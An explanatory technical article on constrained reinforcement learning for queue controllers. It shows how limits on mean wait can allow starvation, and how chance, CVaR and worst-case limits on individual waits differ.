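# Average-cost constraints and guarantees on long waits: expected cost, chance constraints, CVaR and worst-case limits

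## Waiting times and the four ways to limit them

When more people, vehicles or jobs arrive than can be served at once, a queue forms, and a person or device has to choose which to serve next. A traffic signal chooses among the roads that meet at a junction, a triage desk among patients, and a scheduler among the jobs on a shared computer. Engineers call all of these controllers. They used to write the rules by hand, but many now train controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions, receives a numerical score after each one and gradually learns to favour the decisions that score well. The score usually reflects an average. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021), most recent learned traffic signals are designed for high throughput or a short average travel time.

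The average wait can be short even if one vehicle never gets through. Suppose a signal at a junction of two busy roads and a quiet lane always gives green to the approach with the most vehicles waiting. In one hour, 900 vehicles from the busy roads cross after an average wait of 20 seconds. A single car waits in the lane for the whole hour, because at every change of the lights one of the busy roads has at least two vehicles waiting. Including the car's 3,600 seconds raises the average to 24 seconds over 901 vehicles. A record of completed crossings omits the car, so the average it gives is still 20 seconds.

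Raeis and Leon-Garcia trace the problem to scores that depend only on queue length. Because these scores don't include how long each vehicle has already waited, they can leave some vehicles with intolerable waits. Researchers at NYU describe a similar problem in data networks, where scheduling methods designed around average delay are inadequate when each packet has its own strict deadline.

An individual's *waiting time* runs from its arrival to the start of its service. The *age* of an individual still in the queue is how long it has waited so far. A controller in operation can observe ages but not waiting times, because a waiting time is known only once the wait ends. For this reason, Raeis and Leon-Garcia based their score on age, which they call "partial waiting time". *Starvation* means that the controller repeatedly passes over an individual, or a whole stream of arrivals such as one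 approach road, so that its wait has no useful bound. By this definition, the car in the lane starves, but a patient guaranteed a turn by four o'clock does not, even if the wait is long.

### Policies, costs and the constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes it, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a *reward*. For the traffic signal, the state might consist of the queue lengths and the current lights, the action is the choice of the next green, and the reward could be the number of vehicles that cross. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the controller uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A *cost* is a second number, received with the reward, that measures something the designer wants to keep low.

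Training usually runs in *episodes* of limited length, such as one simulated day, after which the simulator resets. *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020) found this convention throughout the literature on learned signal control and described it as puzzling, because real traffic has no final state. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a future reward or cost, once for each step until it occurs. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a cost 500 steps ahead by less than 0.01.

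These pieces make up a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give its standard form, here with a single cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

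The state and action at step t are $s_t$ and $a_t$, the reward is r, the cost is c, and the limit is d. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the mean over random arrivals, service times, and any random choices the policy makes. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, Eitan Altman proved in 1999 that the best policy in a finite CMDP may have to choose among actions at random to meet its limits exactly. For systems that run indefinitely, designers often replace the discounted sum with the average cost per step.

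Waiting was an early application of this theory. The publisher Routledge lists delays, losses and throughput among the competing aims in its description of Altman's book on CMDPs. *Computing average optimal constrained policies in stochastic dynamic programming* (2001) considers a controller that minimises the average cost of service while keeping the average cost of delay under a limit.

The natural cost for such a controller is the number of individuals in the queue, because each one adds one step of waiting per step. By Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average number in line equals the arrival rate times the average wait, so a limit on the average queue also limits the average wait. At the junction above, 15 vehicles a minute and a 20-second wait give an average of five vehicles in line. The stuck car raises this to six, whether it has been there for an hour or a week.

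How does a learning program respect the limit d? The usual device is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on cost. The program trains its policy on the penalised reward r − λc, with no constraint at all. It then measures the policy's expected cost $J_c$, compares it with the limit, and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\},$$

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is a mean wait of 5 minutes and η is 0.1. A measured mean of 7 raises λ by 0.2, so that waiting hurts the score more in the next round; a measured mean of 4 lowers λ by 0.1, and the program can go back to chasing reward. The two adjustments alternate until, if all goes well, the price settles at a level where the policy just meets the limit. This alternation still drives current methods, among them those in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based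 Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026).

The expected-cost form is popular partly because means add, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the expected value of reward plus a multiple of cost equals the expected reward plus the same multiple of expected cost. Percentiles do not add this way, so limits on the tail need extra techniques. But the multiplier depends only on the gap between the mean and its limit, so two policies with the same mean wait produce the same multiplier, regardless of how the waiting is distributed among people.

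### Four limits

Let W be the waiting time of a person picked at random from everyone who arrives, including those still in line. The limits apply directly to W.

An *expected-cost constraint* caps the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le d.$$

This is the simplest form of the CMDP limit. In general, the cost can be anything a designer can count. We first take its sum, average or discounted sum over time, then take the mean of the result over all randomness.

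A *chance constraint* caps the probability of a long wait:

$$P(W > w_0) \le \delta.$$

The limit "at most 5% wait over 30 minutes" has $w_0$ = 30 and δ = 0.05. It can also be written as a requirement that the 95th percentile of W not exceed 30 minutes. In finance, such a percentile is called value-at-risk (VaR). Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, find VaR most useful where failure is a clear-cut event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. They also note that VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. This matters for waiting times, because a wait that exceeds 30 minutes could last 31 minutes or 300.

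*Conditional value-at-risk*, CVaR, fills that gap. At level 95% it is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, and a CVaR constraint caps that mean. The general formula, for a level β, is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(W) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(W-\nu)^+\big]\Big\} \le d,$$

where $(W-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which a wait exceeds ν, and zero if it does not. The formula tries every cut-off ν, adds to it the average excess over the cut-off, scaled up by the size of the tail, and keeps the smallest total. A cut-off at the VaR gives that smallest total. Readers who go to the literature should check which end of the distribution the level refers to: Chow and colleagues would write 95% where *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) has 5%.

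A *worst-case constraint* allows no exceptions, or none with positive probability:

$$P(W \le w_{\max}) = 1.$$

Mathematicians say that such a limit holds "almost surely", and *Saute RL* (2022) poses the whole learning problem in this form. No wait exceeds $w_{\max}$ if no age in the queue does, so a controller can check the condition by tracking ages. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that hard limits at every step are difficult to learn, and that designers often add a separate mechanism to enforce them. The natural mechanism for a queue is a *timeout rule*, which overrides the policy and serves the longest-waiting individual once its age passes a threshold. Some waits may still exceed the limit, because if forty individuals pass the threshold together, a single server has to take them one by one.

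Some of these limits imply others. CVaR is never smaller than the VaR at the same level (*An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs*, 2025), so a policy that keeps its 95% CVaR within 10 minutes also keeps at least 95% of waits within 10 minutes. The maximum is never smaller than the CVaR. The mean can be larger or smaller than the percentile, so limiting one does not guarantee the same limit on the other.

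### One hundred jobs

For example, if 98 of a computer's 100 jobs waited 1 minute and the other 2 waited 200 minutes, the mean wait is (98 × 1 + 2 × 200) / 100 = 4.98 minutes. The 95th percentile is 1 minute. The 95% CVaR is the mean wait of the worst 5% of jobs, which is (2 × 200 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 80.6 minutes. The maximum is 200 minutes.

| Kind of limit | Limit | Result for the 100 jobs | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
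| Expected cost | Mean at most 5 minutes | 4.98 minutes | Yes |
| Chance constraint | At least 95% within 10 minutes | 98% within 10 minutes | Yes |
| CVaR at 95% | At most 10 minutes | 80.6 minutes | No |
| Worst case | No wait over 10 minutes | 200 minutes | No |

The measured mean wait is 0.02 minutes under the limit, so a program that trains with a Lagrange multiplier on the mean would slightly reduce the penalty on waiting.

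CVaR here is the mean wait of the worst 5% of jobs. Many texts introduce it as the mean of all outcomes at or above the percentile. The 95th percentile here is 1 minute, and every job waited at least that long, so that definition gives 4.98, the mean over all jobs. Averaging only the jobs strictly above the percentile gives 200, which is also not the mean of the worst 5%. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that the simple definition works as intended only for continuous variables, and fails when the exact percentile value has positive probability. Logged waiting times often repeat the same value, since many jobs start immediately or after the same rounded minute.

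Rockafellar and Uryasev, who had introduced the optimisation of CVaR, worked out the general case in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, explicitly with finite samples in mind. Their CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the losses beyond it. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist describe it the same way in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*. In the example, 2 of the 5 percentage points lie beyond the percentile and 3 lie on it, so the CVaR is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 1 = 80.6. The minimisation formula gives the same number without special treatment. A cut-off of 0 gives 99.6, 10 gives 86, and 1 gives 1 + (2 × 199) / 5 = 80.6, which is the minimum.

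If the 98 quick jobs still wait 1 minute each, the other two can each wait up to 10 minutes under the maximum limit, 23.5 minutes under the CVaR limit and 201 minutes under the mean limit. Under the chance constraint they can wait forever, because two jobs are only 2% of the total and the constraint allows 5% to exceed its threshold. Here the chance constraint is the loosest of the four limits on the longest waits, although people often adopt it as the stricter and more modern target.

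CVaR is also an average, but only over the longest waits, here the longest 5%. If 999 of 1,000 jobs wait 1 minute each, the last job could wait 4,001 minutes under the mean limit of 5 minutes, and 451 minutes under the CVaR limit of 10 minutes. Only the worst-case limit keeps every wait to at most 10 minutes, however many jobs there are.

Stricter limits on waiting times reduce speed or capacity, a loss called *conservatism*. A computer that must rush to an old job may have to interrupt a batch it could have finished efficiently, and a traffic signal that turns green for one car stops a whole column. How much conservatism a controller can tolerate depends on its *load* ρ, the share of time the server must work just to keep up with arrivals. The server is idle half the time at ρ = 0.5 but only 2% of the time at ρ = 0.98.

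### The tail of what?

So far we have taken the mean and the tail over individual jobs, but in queueing the *unit* can also be a stream, a time step or a whole episode. In papers, a guarantee on "the tail" can refer to any of these units, and a reader who assumes the wrong one will badly misjudge the guarantee.

Waits can also be measured by stream, such as all the jobs from one department. Suppose that the two slow jobs were the only ones from a small department and the other 98 came from a large one. Although 98% of all jobs started within 10 minutes, the small department's mean wait was 200 minutes, and neither of its jobs started within 10. In their work on traffic signals, Raeis and Leon-Garcia judge delay for individual vehicles, whatever their direction, by the 0.95 quantile among other measures, but they judge throughput for each direction of traffic as a whole. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement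 Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) likewise reports both the 99th percentile of waits and "maximum starvation", which is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any one approach exceeds 60 seconds.

Counting time steps instead of jobs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the 100 jobs arrive over 400 minutes, and the second slow job arrives just as the first one starts. Each slow job stays in the queue for 190 minutes after its first 10 minutes of waiting. These periods don't overlap, so for 380 of the 400 minutes the queue contains a job that has waited too long. Only 2% of the jobs have a long wait, but one is in progress 95% of the time.

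A high share of safe steps also does not guarantee a high share of safe episodes. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement that a system stay safe throughout an episode with one on the probability of safety averaged over the steps, and notes that the second condition is necessary for the first but not sufficient. If every episode has 100 steps and exactly one of them is unsafe, 99% of steps are safe but no episode is safe throughout. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes a probability limit on the whole trajectory from a limit on expected cumulative cost. A suitable choice of cost can make the second imply the first, but the two are not equivalent.

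The mistake that is hardest to notice is measuring risk over whole episodes, because much of the theory of risk in reinforcement learning uses the episode as its unit. Chow and colleagues, for instance, place their chance and CVaR constraints on the total cost accumulated over an episode. At a service desk, an episode might be one day of 480 minutes, and the cost might be the total time that everyone spends in the queue. Suppose 1,000 people come every day. Of these, 999 wait 1 minute each, and the first to arrive, whose request the policy ranks last, waits from opening to closing and goes home unserved. The daily total is 999 + 480 = 1,479 minutes. Since it is the same every day, its mean, 95th percentile, CVaR and maximum are all 1,479. With a limit of 1,500, the desk passes all four tests even though one person goes unserved every day. The tests miss this because they measure how the total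 varies between days, and the long wait occurs within each day. If the simulator also clears the queue each night, the unserved person has no completed wait to record.

Some designs state a limit for one unit but enforce it on another. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, set sensible limits for each light, including one on how many times in a row it can miss its turn. But the learning algorithm receives a penalty averaged over the 12 lights of each intersection and then over all intersections. In a network of ten intersections, one light that always breaks its limit adds 1/120, or about 0.8%, to that average, so an expected-cost limit of 1% would let it stay red.

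### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to choosing among these limits. Only calculations and proofs can establish whether a limit permits starvation, and their results hold for every queue that fits their assumptions. They cannot show how often a trained controller actually starves jobs. Statistical theory can determine how many waits an operator must record for a reliable estimate of the tail. With a hundred jobs, for example, the 95% CVaR is the average of only the five longest waits.

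Simulations can test competing policies on identical arrivals, so any difference in waits comes from the policy, but the results hold only within the assumed traffic model. Recorded workloads from real computers include real bursts and lulls, but they don't show how users would respond to a new scheduler, which a live test can. Hospitals and call centres have worked under waiting-time targets for years, and their records can show how staff behave when managers hold them to a percentile or a maximum. Staffing, budgets and demand also changed over those years, so it is hard to isolate the targets' effect.

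## What a limit on the average allows: calculations and proofs

Queueing theory lets us calculate exactly what a limit on the mean permits in simple queues. The main example is a desk that serves one person at a time. People arrive independently of one another at an average rate of 0.9 a minute, and a service takes 1 minute on average, so the load ρ is 0.9. Service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few last several minutes. If the desk takes people in order of arrival, the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) = 9 minutes.

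There are at least five ways a policy can meet a limit on the mean while some people wait almost forever. They work differently, and preventing one often does not prevent the others.

### Pooling two streams

Suppose the arrivals form two streams, 0.85 a minute in the first and 0.05 in the second, and the desk always prefers the first. It never interrupts a service, which makes the priority *non-preemptive*. *The M/G/1 priority system*, a chapter of teaching notes, derives the mean waits by adding up the work that stands between a new arrival and the desk. A first-stream arrival waits for the service in progress, which has 0.9 minutes left on average (counting zero when the desk is idle), and then for the first-stream people already in line. A mean wait of $W_1$ implies $0.85\,W_1$ such people, and each needs a minute:

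$$W_1 = 0.9 + 0.85\,W_1, \quad \text{so} \quad W_1 = 6.$$

A second-stream arrival waits for all of these, for the second-stream people ahead of it, and for everyone in the first stream who turns up during its own wait:

$$W_2 = 0.9 + 0.85\,W_1 + 0.05\,W_2 + 0.85\,W_2, \quad \text{so} \quad W_2 = 60.$$

Of these 60 minutes, 51 go to people who arrived later.

Seventeen of every 18 people belong to the first stream, so the overall mean is (17 × 6 + 60)/18 = 9 minutes. This is exactly the mean under first come, first served. The agreement follows from a conservation law that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for random arrivals. If $\rho_k$ is the load from stream k and $W_k$ its mean wait, then

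$$\sum_k \rho_k W_k$$

has the same value under every order of service in the class he considered. At the desk, strict priority gives 0.85 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.1, and order of arrival gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

This is because the total work waiting at the desk doesn't depend on who goes next, as Virtamo explains in *Priority queues*. Each arrival adds its own service time, and the desk removes one minute of work per minute, whoever is being served.

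Dijkstra gave an even shorter proof for a single server in *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982). If two people already in line, whom the desk would serve one after the other, swap places, the person who moves back waits longer by the other's service time, and the person who moves forward waits less by the other's. When each wait is multiplied by that person's own service time, the two changes cancel. A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the sum of these products is the same in every order.

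If both streams have the same mean service time, as they do here, Virtamo's version of the law also fixes the mean number of people in line, and therefore the pooled mean wait. Either every order of service then meets a given limit on the pooled mean, or none does. A Lagrange multiplier on that mean cannot make a learning program avoid strict priority, because strict priority gives the same pooled mean wait as any other order.

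The smaller the second stream, the longer its members can wait. If it shrinks towards nothing while the total load stays at 0.9, its mean wait rises towards 0.9/0.1² = 90 minutes. At a total load of 0.95, it rises towards 380 minutes, while the mean across both streams is 19 minutes. Everyone still reaches the desk eventually as long as the total load is below 1. But if the first stream alone keeps the desk fully busy, the second stream's queue grows without bound.

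Kleinrock's law doesn't fix the pooled mean if the order depends on how long each service will take. A policy can then lower the mean by making a few people wait much longer. *The M/G/1 priority system* calculates the effect of always serving the shortest job first. At a load of 0.9, the mean wait falls from 9 to 3.2 minutes, but a job that needs 5 minutes of service waits 48 minutes on average, and a job that needs 10 minutes waits 89. At a load of 0.95, the mean falls from 19 to 5.3 minutes, but the 10-minute job waits 373. The change makes a limit on the mean easier to meet, and because more than 95% of jobs gain from it, even typical users in a survey would favour it.

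### Serving the newest first

Long waits can also arise within a single stream, for example when the desk always calls the person who arrived last. Swapping two people with the same service time out of arrival order leaves their total wait unchanged but spreads the waits out. Suppose one person arrives at minute 0 and another at minute 10, and the desk has openings at minutes 12 and 20. Serving them in order of arrival gives waits of 12 and 10 minutes, while the reverse order gives 20 and 2. Both pairs average 11, but the sum of squares rises from 244 to 404.

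The *second moment* of the wait, the mean of its square, measures this spread. In either order, a person who arrives at a busy desk waits 10 minutes on average. Under first come, first served, that wait follows an exponential distribution, with a second moment of 2/(1 − ρ)² = 200. Under last come, first served, the person must wait until the current service ends and the desk has cleared everyone who arrived in the meantime, including those who arrived during the clearing. The second moment of that wait is 2/(1 − ρ)³ = 2,000. Since 10% of people find the desk idle and don't wait at all, the figures for everyone are

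$$\frac{2\rho}{(1-\rho)^2} = 180 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2\rho}{(1-\rho)^3} = 1{,}800.$$

The ratio is 1/(1 − ρ), so it grows with the load. At ρ = 0.98 it is 50.

Kingman had shown that first come, first served gives the smallest possible variance in waiting time. *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time in a Queueing System* (2011) proves that last come, first served gives the largest, under the same very weak conditions on arrivals and service times. At the desk, the mean wait is 9 minutes under both rules, but the standard deviation is about 10 minutes under first come, first served and about 41 under last come, first served.

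The difference is even larger for very long waits. When the desk serves people in order of arrival, about 0.2% of them wait more than an hour, and a ten-hour wait practically never happens. When it serves the newest first, the standard formula for this queue gives 3.2% waiting more than an hour and about one person in 1,200 waiting more than ten hours. The desk receives 1,296 people in 24 hours, so roughly one person a day waits more than ten hours.

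### Ignoring age

A policy that considers how many people are in line, but not how long they have waited, can leave one of them there indefinitely with little effect on the mean wait. The size of the effect follows from Little's law, which states that the mean number in line equals the arrival rate times the mean wait. The law holds because adding up the number in line minute by minute gives the same total of person-minutes as adding up everyone's waits, apart from waits that straddle the ends of the period. For example, a car stuck at a junction contributes one car-minute every minute, so it adds only 1 to the mean number waiting. If 24 cars arrive per minute, this adds 1/24 of a minute, or 2.5 seconds, to the mean wait.

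At the junction of two busy roads and a quiet lane, the longest-queue rule would hold the lane's single car for ever if arrivals were perfectly regular. With random arrivals, the car would eventually get a green light. If each green lasts 30 seconds, each busy road receives 12 vehicles a minute, and ties go to the busy roads, the car can go only when the lights change while both busy roads are empty. The chance that no vehicle arrives in 30 seconds on the busy road with the red light is $e^{-6}$, about 0.25%, so the car waits more than three hours on average.

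A network switch, which passes data packets from inputs to outputs, can follow an efficient scheduling rule and still leave a packet waiting forever. In *Achieving 100% Throughput in an Input-Queued Switch*, McKeown, Mekkittikul and colleagues (1999) proved that a longest-queue-first rule keeps the queues stable under independent random arrivals, at any load that doesn't oversubscribe an input or output. The proof shows that the sum of squared queue lengths tends to fall whenever it is large. A queue with one packet adds only 1 to that sum, however long the packet has waited. In their example of a switch with two inputs and two outputs, continuous arrivals at a competing queue keep such a packet waiting permanently.

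Ji, Joo and Shroff (2010), in *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks*, call this the "last packet problem", because it affects the end of a message, when no more packets arrive to lengthen the queue. They simulated a small wireless network in which two flows kept sending packets while a third had only ten to send. The delay of the packet at the head of the short flow grew linearly over a million time slots. In a larger simulated network with nine flows, a queue-length rule and a delay-based rule had similar average queues, but one flow with rare bursts, which carried too little traffic to noticeably affect the average, had a far longer tail of delays under the queue-length rule.

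Both groups remedied this by using packets' age to decide which to serve. McKeown and colleagues proved that serving the oldest packets first also keeps the switch stable, and Ji and colleagues proved that their delay-based rule can support any load strictly within the network's capacity. In these models, then, using age did not reduce the load the system could carry.

### Discounting late waits

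A discounted limit gives little weight to a wait that starts late. Suppose that a person in line costs 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. An endless wait that begins at step 0 costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If it begins at step 500, the total is

$$0.99^{500} \times 100 \approx 0.66.$$

If each step lasts 5 seconds, step 500 comes after about 42 minutes. A discount factor closer to 1 helps by giving late waits more weight. At 0.999, the same late wait has a discounted cost of 606 out of a possible 1,000.

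A limit on discounted cost can even be met when the desk never serves one of its streams. In the earlier example with two streams, let the cost now be the number of people in line at each one-minute step. A limit of 1,000 on the discounted total at γ = 0.99 then corresponds to a weighted average of 10 people. If the desk serves only the first stream, that stream keeps 4.8 people in line on average. The second starts with nobody in line and grows by 0.05 people a minute, which adds 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 = 4.95 to the weighted average. The sum is about 9.8, so the policy meets the limit, although an average of 72 people from the second stream are in line after 24 hours.

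A limit on the long-run average number waiting would rule this policy out, because the average keeps growing. It would still allow the single stuck car, which never adds more than 1 to the average. But the problem returns if training uses short episodes, because over 200 minutes the abandoned stream averages five people in line and the total is again about 9.8.

### Mixing good and bad episodes

An expected cost is a mean over episodes as well as over time. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, its expected cost is 10. It therefore meets a limit of 10, although no episode has a cost of 10.

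Optimisation can produce such a policy even if nobody intends harm. Suppose the desk can run each day in a careful mode, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or in a fast mode, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 100. Using the fast mode every day breaks the limit, and using the careful mode every day leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy under the expected limit is to run the fast mode on a random 10% of days, for an average reward of 1.1.

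Altman's theorem that an optimal policy may need to randomise therefore matters to the people in line. A small amount of randomness can be enough. For a broad class of finite problems with K limits on long-run average cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a controller never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted costs. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness.

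When a policy makes its random choice matters more to individuals than how much it randomises. Expected cost depends on a policy only through its *occupancy measure*, the expected time that the system spends in each combination of state and action. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum have studied how to represent a randomised policy's occupancy measure as a weighted average of other occupancy measures. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that, if every episode eventually ends and a technical condition holds, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals on d criteria. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (2011) finds an optimal policy under m constraints that combines at most m + 1 deterministic policies.

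A controller can carry out such a mixture by drawing one policy at the start of an episode and following it to the end. If some of the policies never serve a particular person, and the desk draws one of them in the morning, that person will not be served that day. If the desk instead made a fresh draw at every decision, with a 10% chance of calling this person each time, the chance of 100 refusals in a row would be about 0.003%.

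One response is to require the time-average cost along the *sample path*, meaning the individual run of the system, to stay below the limit with probability one, as Ross and Varadarajan (1989) do in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. The 90/10 mixture fails this test if its draw is permanent, since 10% of runs have an average of 100. A desk that makes a new draw every morning would pass, because its bad days average out over the years. Ross and Varadarajan note that sample-path limits and limits on expected average cost are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others.

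*Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, their 1991 sequel, treats systems that can settle into one of several separate sets of states and never leave it. If any policy meets the sample-path limit in such a system, there is a nearly optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Those results assume a known model. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) claims to be the first work to consider hard sample-path constraints in the learning setting.

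Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem with a limit on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle, the basis of most methods for sequential decisions, requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Sample-path limits don't have this problem. The 90/10 mixture suggests why expected limits do. Once the draw has selected the bad policy, the expected cost from then on is 100, and anyone who applied the limit of 10 afresh would reject it. The original plan still follows the bad policy because its limit applies to the average calculated before the draw, which includes the good episodes.

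*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) restores a form of the principle by changing the constraint at later states. In the mixture, the limit would become 0 after the good draw and 100 after the bad one, which average to 10 when weighted by the probabilities of the draws. This makes the mathematics consistent but does little to protect people who arrive after the bad draw.

A sample-path limit of this kind still applies to an average over time. With strict priority for the first stream, the desk has a long-run average of 8.1 people in line on essentially every run, so it meets a limit of 9 even though the second stream waits an hour.

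### What the average does guarantee

A limit on the mean does restrict how many people can have long waits. *Markov's inequality* states that, for any quantity that is never negative,

$$P(W \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[W]}{a}.$$

If the mean wait is 9 minutes, at most 9/60 = 15% of people can wait 60 minutes or more. If a larger share did, the mean would exceed 9 minutes even if nobody else waited. The share is exactly 15% when 85% of people wait 0 minutes and 15% wait 60, so a mean of 9 minutes can't by itself guarantee a smaller share.

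The same reasoning allows 1.5% to wait ten hours and 0.15% to wait 100 hours. The permitted share falls as the wait grows but never reaches zero. At the desk, the share who actually waited over an hour was far below the bound for one hour. It was 0.2% when people were served in order of arrival and 3.2% when the newest were served first. These shares depend on the arrivals, the service times and the order of service, which a limit on the mean doesn't determine.

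Giving each stream its own limit fixes the pooling problem. If each stream's mean wait must stay within 20 minutes, strict priority fails, because the second stream's mean is 60. By the conservation law, lowering that mean to 20 raises the first stream's from 6 to (8.1 − 0.05 × 20)/0.85 ≈ 8.4 minutes. The few people in the second stream wait 40 minutes less on average, while the many in the first wait less than 2.5 minutes longer. This works only if the limits stay separate during training, and some controllers, such as Satheesh and Powell's for traffic signals, pool them again.

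Limiting each stream's mean separately doesn't control the order in which people within a stream are served, so one person can still wait far longer than the rest. The second stream brings 72 people a day. If 71 of them wait 10 minutes and one waits 730 minutes, just over 12 hours, their mean wait is exactly 20 minutes. Splitting the stream further, by type of request or hour of arrival, shrinks the group whose short waits can offset a long one, but only a limit on each person's wait would rule out such long waits completely.

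A more promising approach is to change the cost at each moment from 1 per person in line to that person's age, meaning the time they have waited so far. Someone who waits W minutes then adds a total of W²/2, so a limit on the expected cost is a limit on the second moment of the wait. At the desk, the average total age of everyone in line is 81 minutes under first come, first served, 347 under strict priority for the first stream, and 810 under last come, first served. A limit of 100 would permit only the first of these. It would also rule out leaving a car stuck for ever, because the car's age, and so its cost, would grow without end.

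Even so, the limit applies to an average. A desk averaging 81 is 19 below the limit, and over a year that difference would cover one wait of about three days. Even with a charge for age, a policy can also confine its long waits to a random 10% of episodes.

### What the exact models leave out

A traffic signal loses time at each change because the junction must clear, whereas the desk switches between streams without delay. Boxma, in *Workloads and waiting times in single-server systems*, analysed queues with such switchover times. The work in the system is then the sum of two independent parts, the work that would be there without any switching and the work present at a moment during a switch. This leads to a "pseudo-conservation" law, whose total includes the effect of switching. Stopping a busy road for one car can therefore raise the overall mean wait, while the same choice at the desk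 would only redistribute the waiting.

The law also need not hold exactly with more than one server, as in a hospital with several doctors or a cluster with many machines. Dijkstra gave a small counterexample with two servers and three people who arrive together and need 1, 1 and 2 minutes. If the two short services go first, the third person waits 1 minute, and the wait multiplied by the service time is 2. If a short and a long service go first, the remaining person also waits 1 minute but needs only 1 minute of service, so the product is 1. The sum of these products, which was constant for one server, now depends on the order.

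The calculations also assume that scheduling doesn't affect who arrives or how much service they need. A patient who has waited for hours may leave, or may need longer treatment by the time a doctor is free. When patients leave untreated, the queue gets shorter, and a controller that counts only the people present would record this as an improvement. Arrival rates also change over the day. A morning rush in the first stream can keep the second from being served until the rush ends, even though the average load over 24 hours is well below 1.

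A learning controller keeps changing its policy, so a long-run average may not exist. *On the Conservation Law and the Performance Space of Single Server* derives a version of the conservation law for running averages that need not converge. This version covers adaptive policies on a single server that never idles while work is waiting, so a learning controller on such a server still faces the trade-off between streams.

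## Chance constraints and CVaR: what they guarantee and how they are imposed

A limit on the mean wait counts every minute of waiting equally, whether it is a person's first or five-hundredth. Chance constraints and CVaR both take account of how long each person waits. When applied to individual waits, a chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint with a different cost, and a CVaR constraint is very nearly one, although textbooks usually present both as alternatives to an expected-cost constraint.

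### Changing the charge for waiting

Take the limit "at most 5% wait over 30 minutes" at the desk with a load of 0.9, where 0.9 people arrive per minute. Suppose the controller pays a charge of 1 at the moment a person's age passes 30 minutes, and nothing before or after. Anyone who waits longer than 30 minutes then costs 1 in total and everyone else costs 0, so the mean charge per person is exactly P(W > 30). The chance constraint becomes

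$$\text{average charge per minute} \;\le\; 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045,$$

or about 65 late people a day. This is an ordinary CMDP limit on average cost, and a program can enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier as before. If the arrival rate is unknown, the controller can subtract 0.05 for every arrival and keep the average of the result at or below zero.

The state has to include how long each person has waited, because you can't tell from the number of people in line who is about to pass 30 minutes. The limit should apply to the long-run average, because discounting would give almost no weight to anyone who becomes late long after the start.

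The minimisation formula for CVaR, known as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, leads to a similar charge. A policy keeps its 95% CVaR within a limit d if there is some cut-off ν for which

$$\nu + 20\,\mathbb{E}\big[(W-\nu)^+\big] \le d,$$

where 20 is 1/(1 − 0.95). To match the term $(W-\nu)^+$, the controller should pay 1 for every minute that a person spends in line past age ν. By Little's law, the average charge per minute is then the mean number of people in line who are older than ν. With d = 40 minutes, the constraint at the desk is

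$$\text{mean number older than } \nu \;\le\; 0.9 \times 0.05 \times (40-\nu).$$

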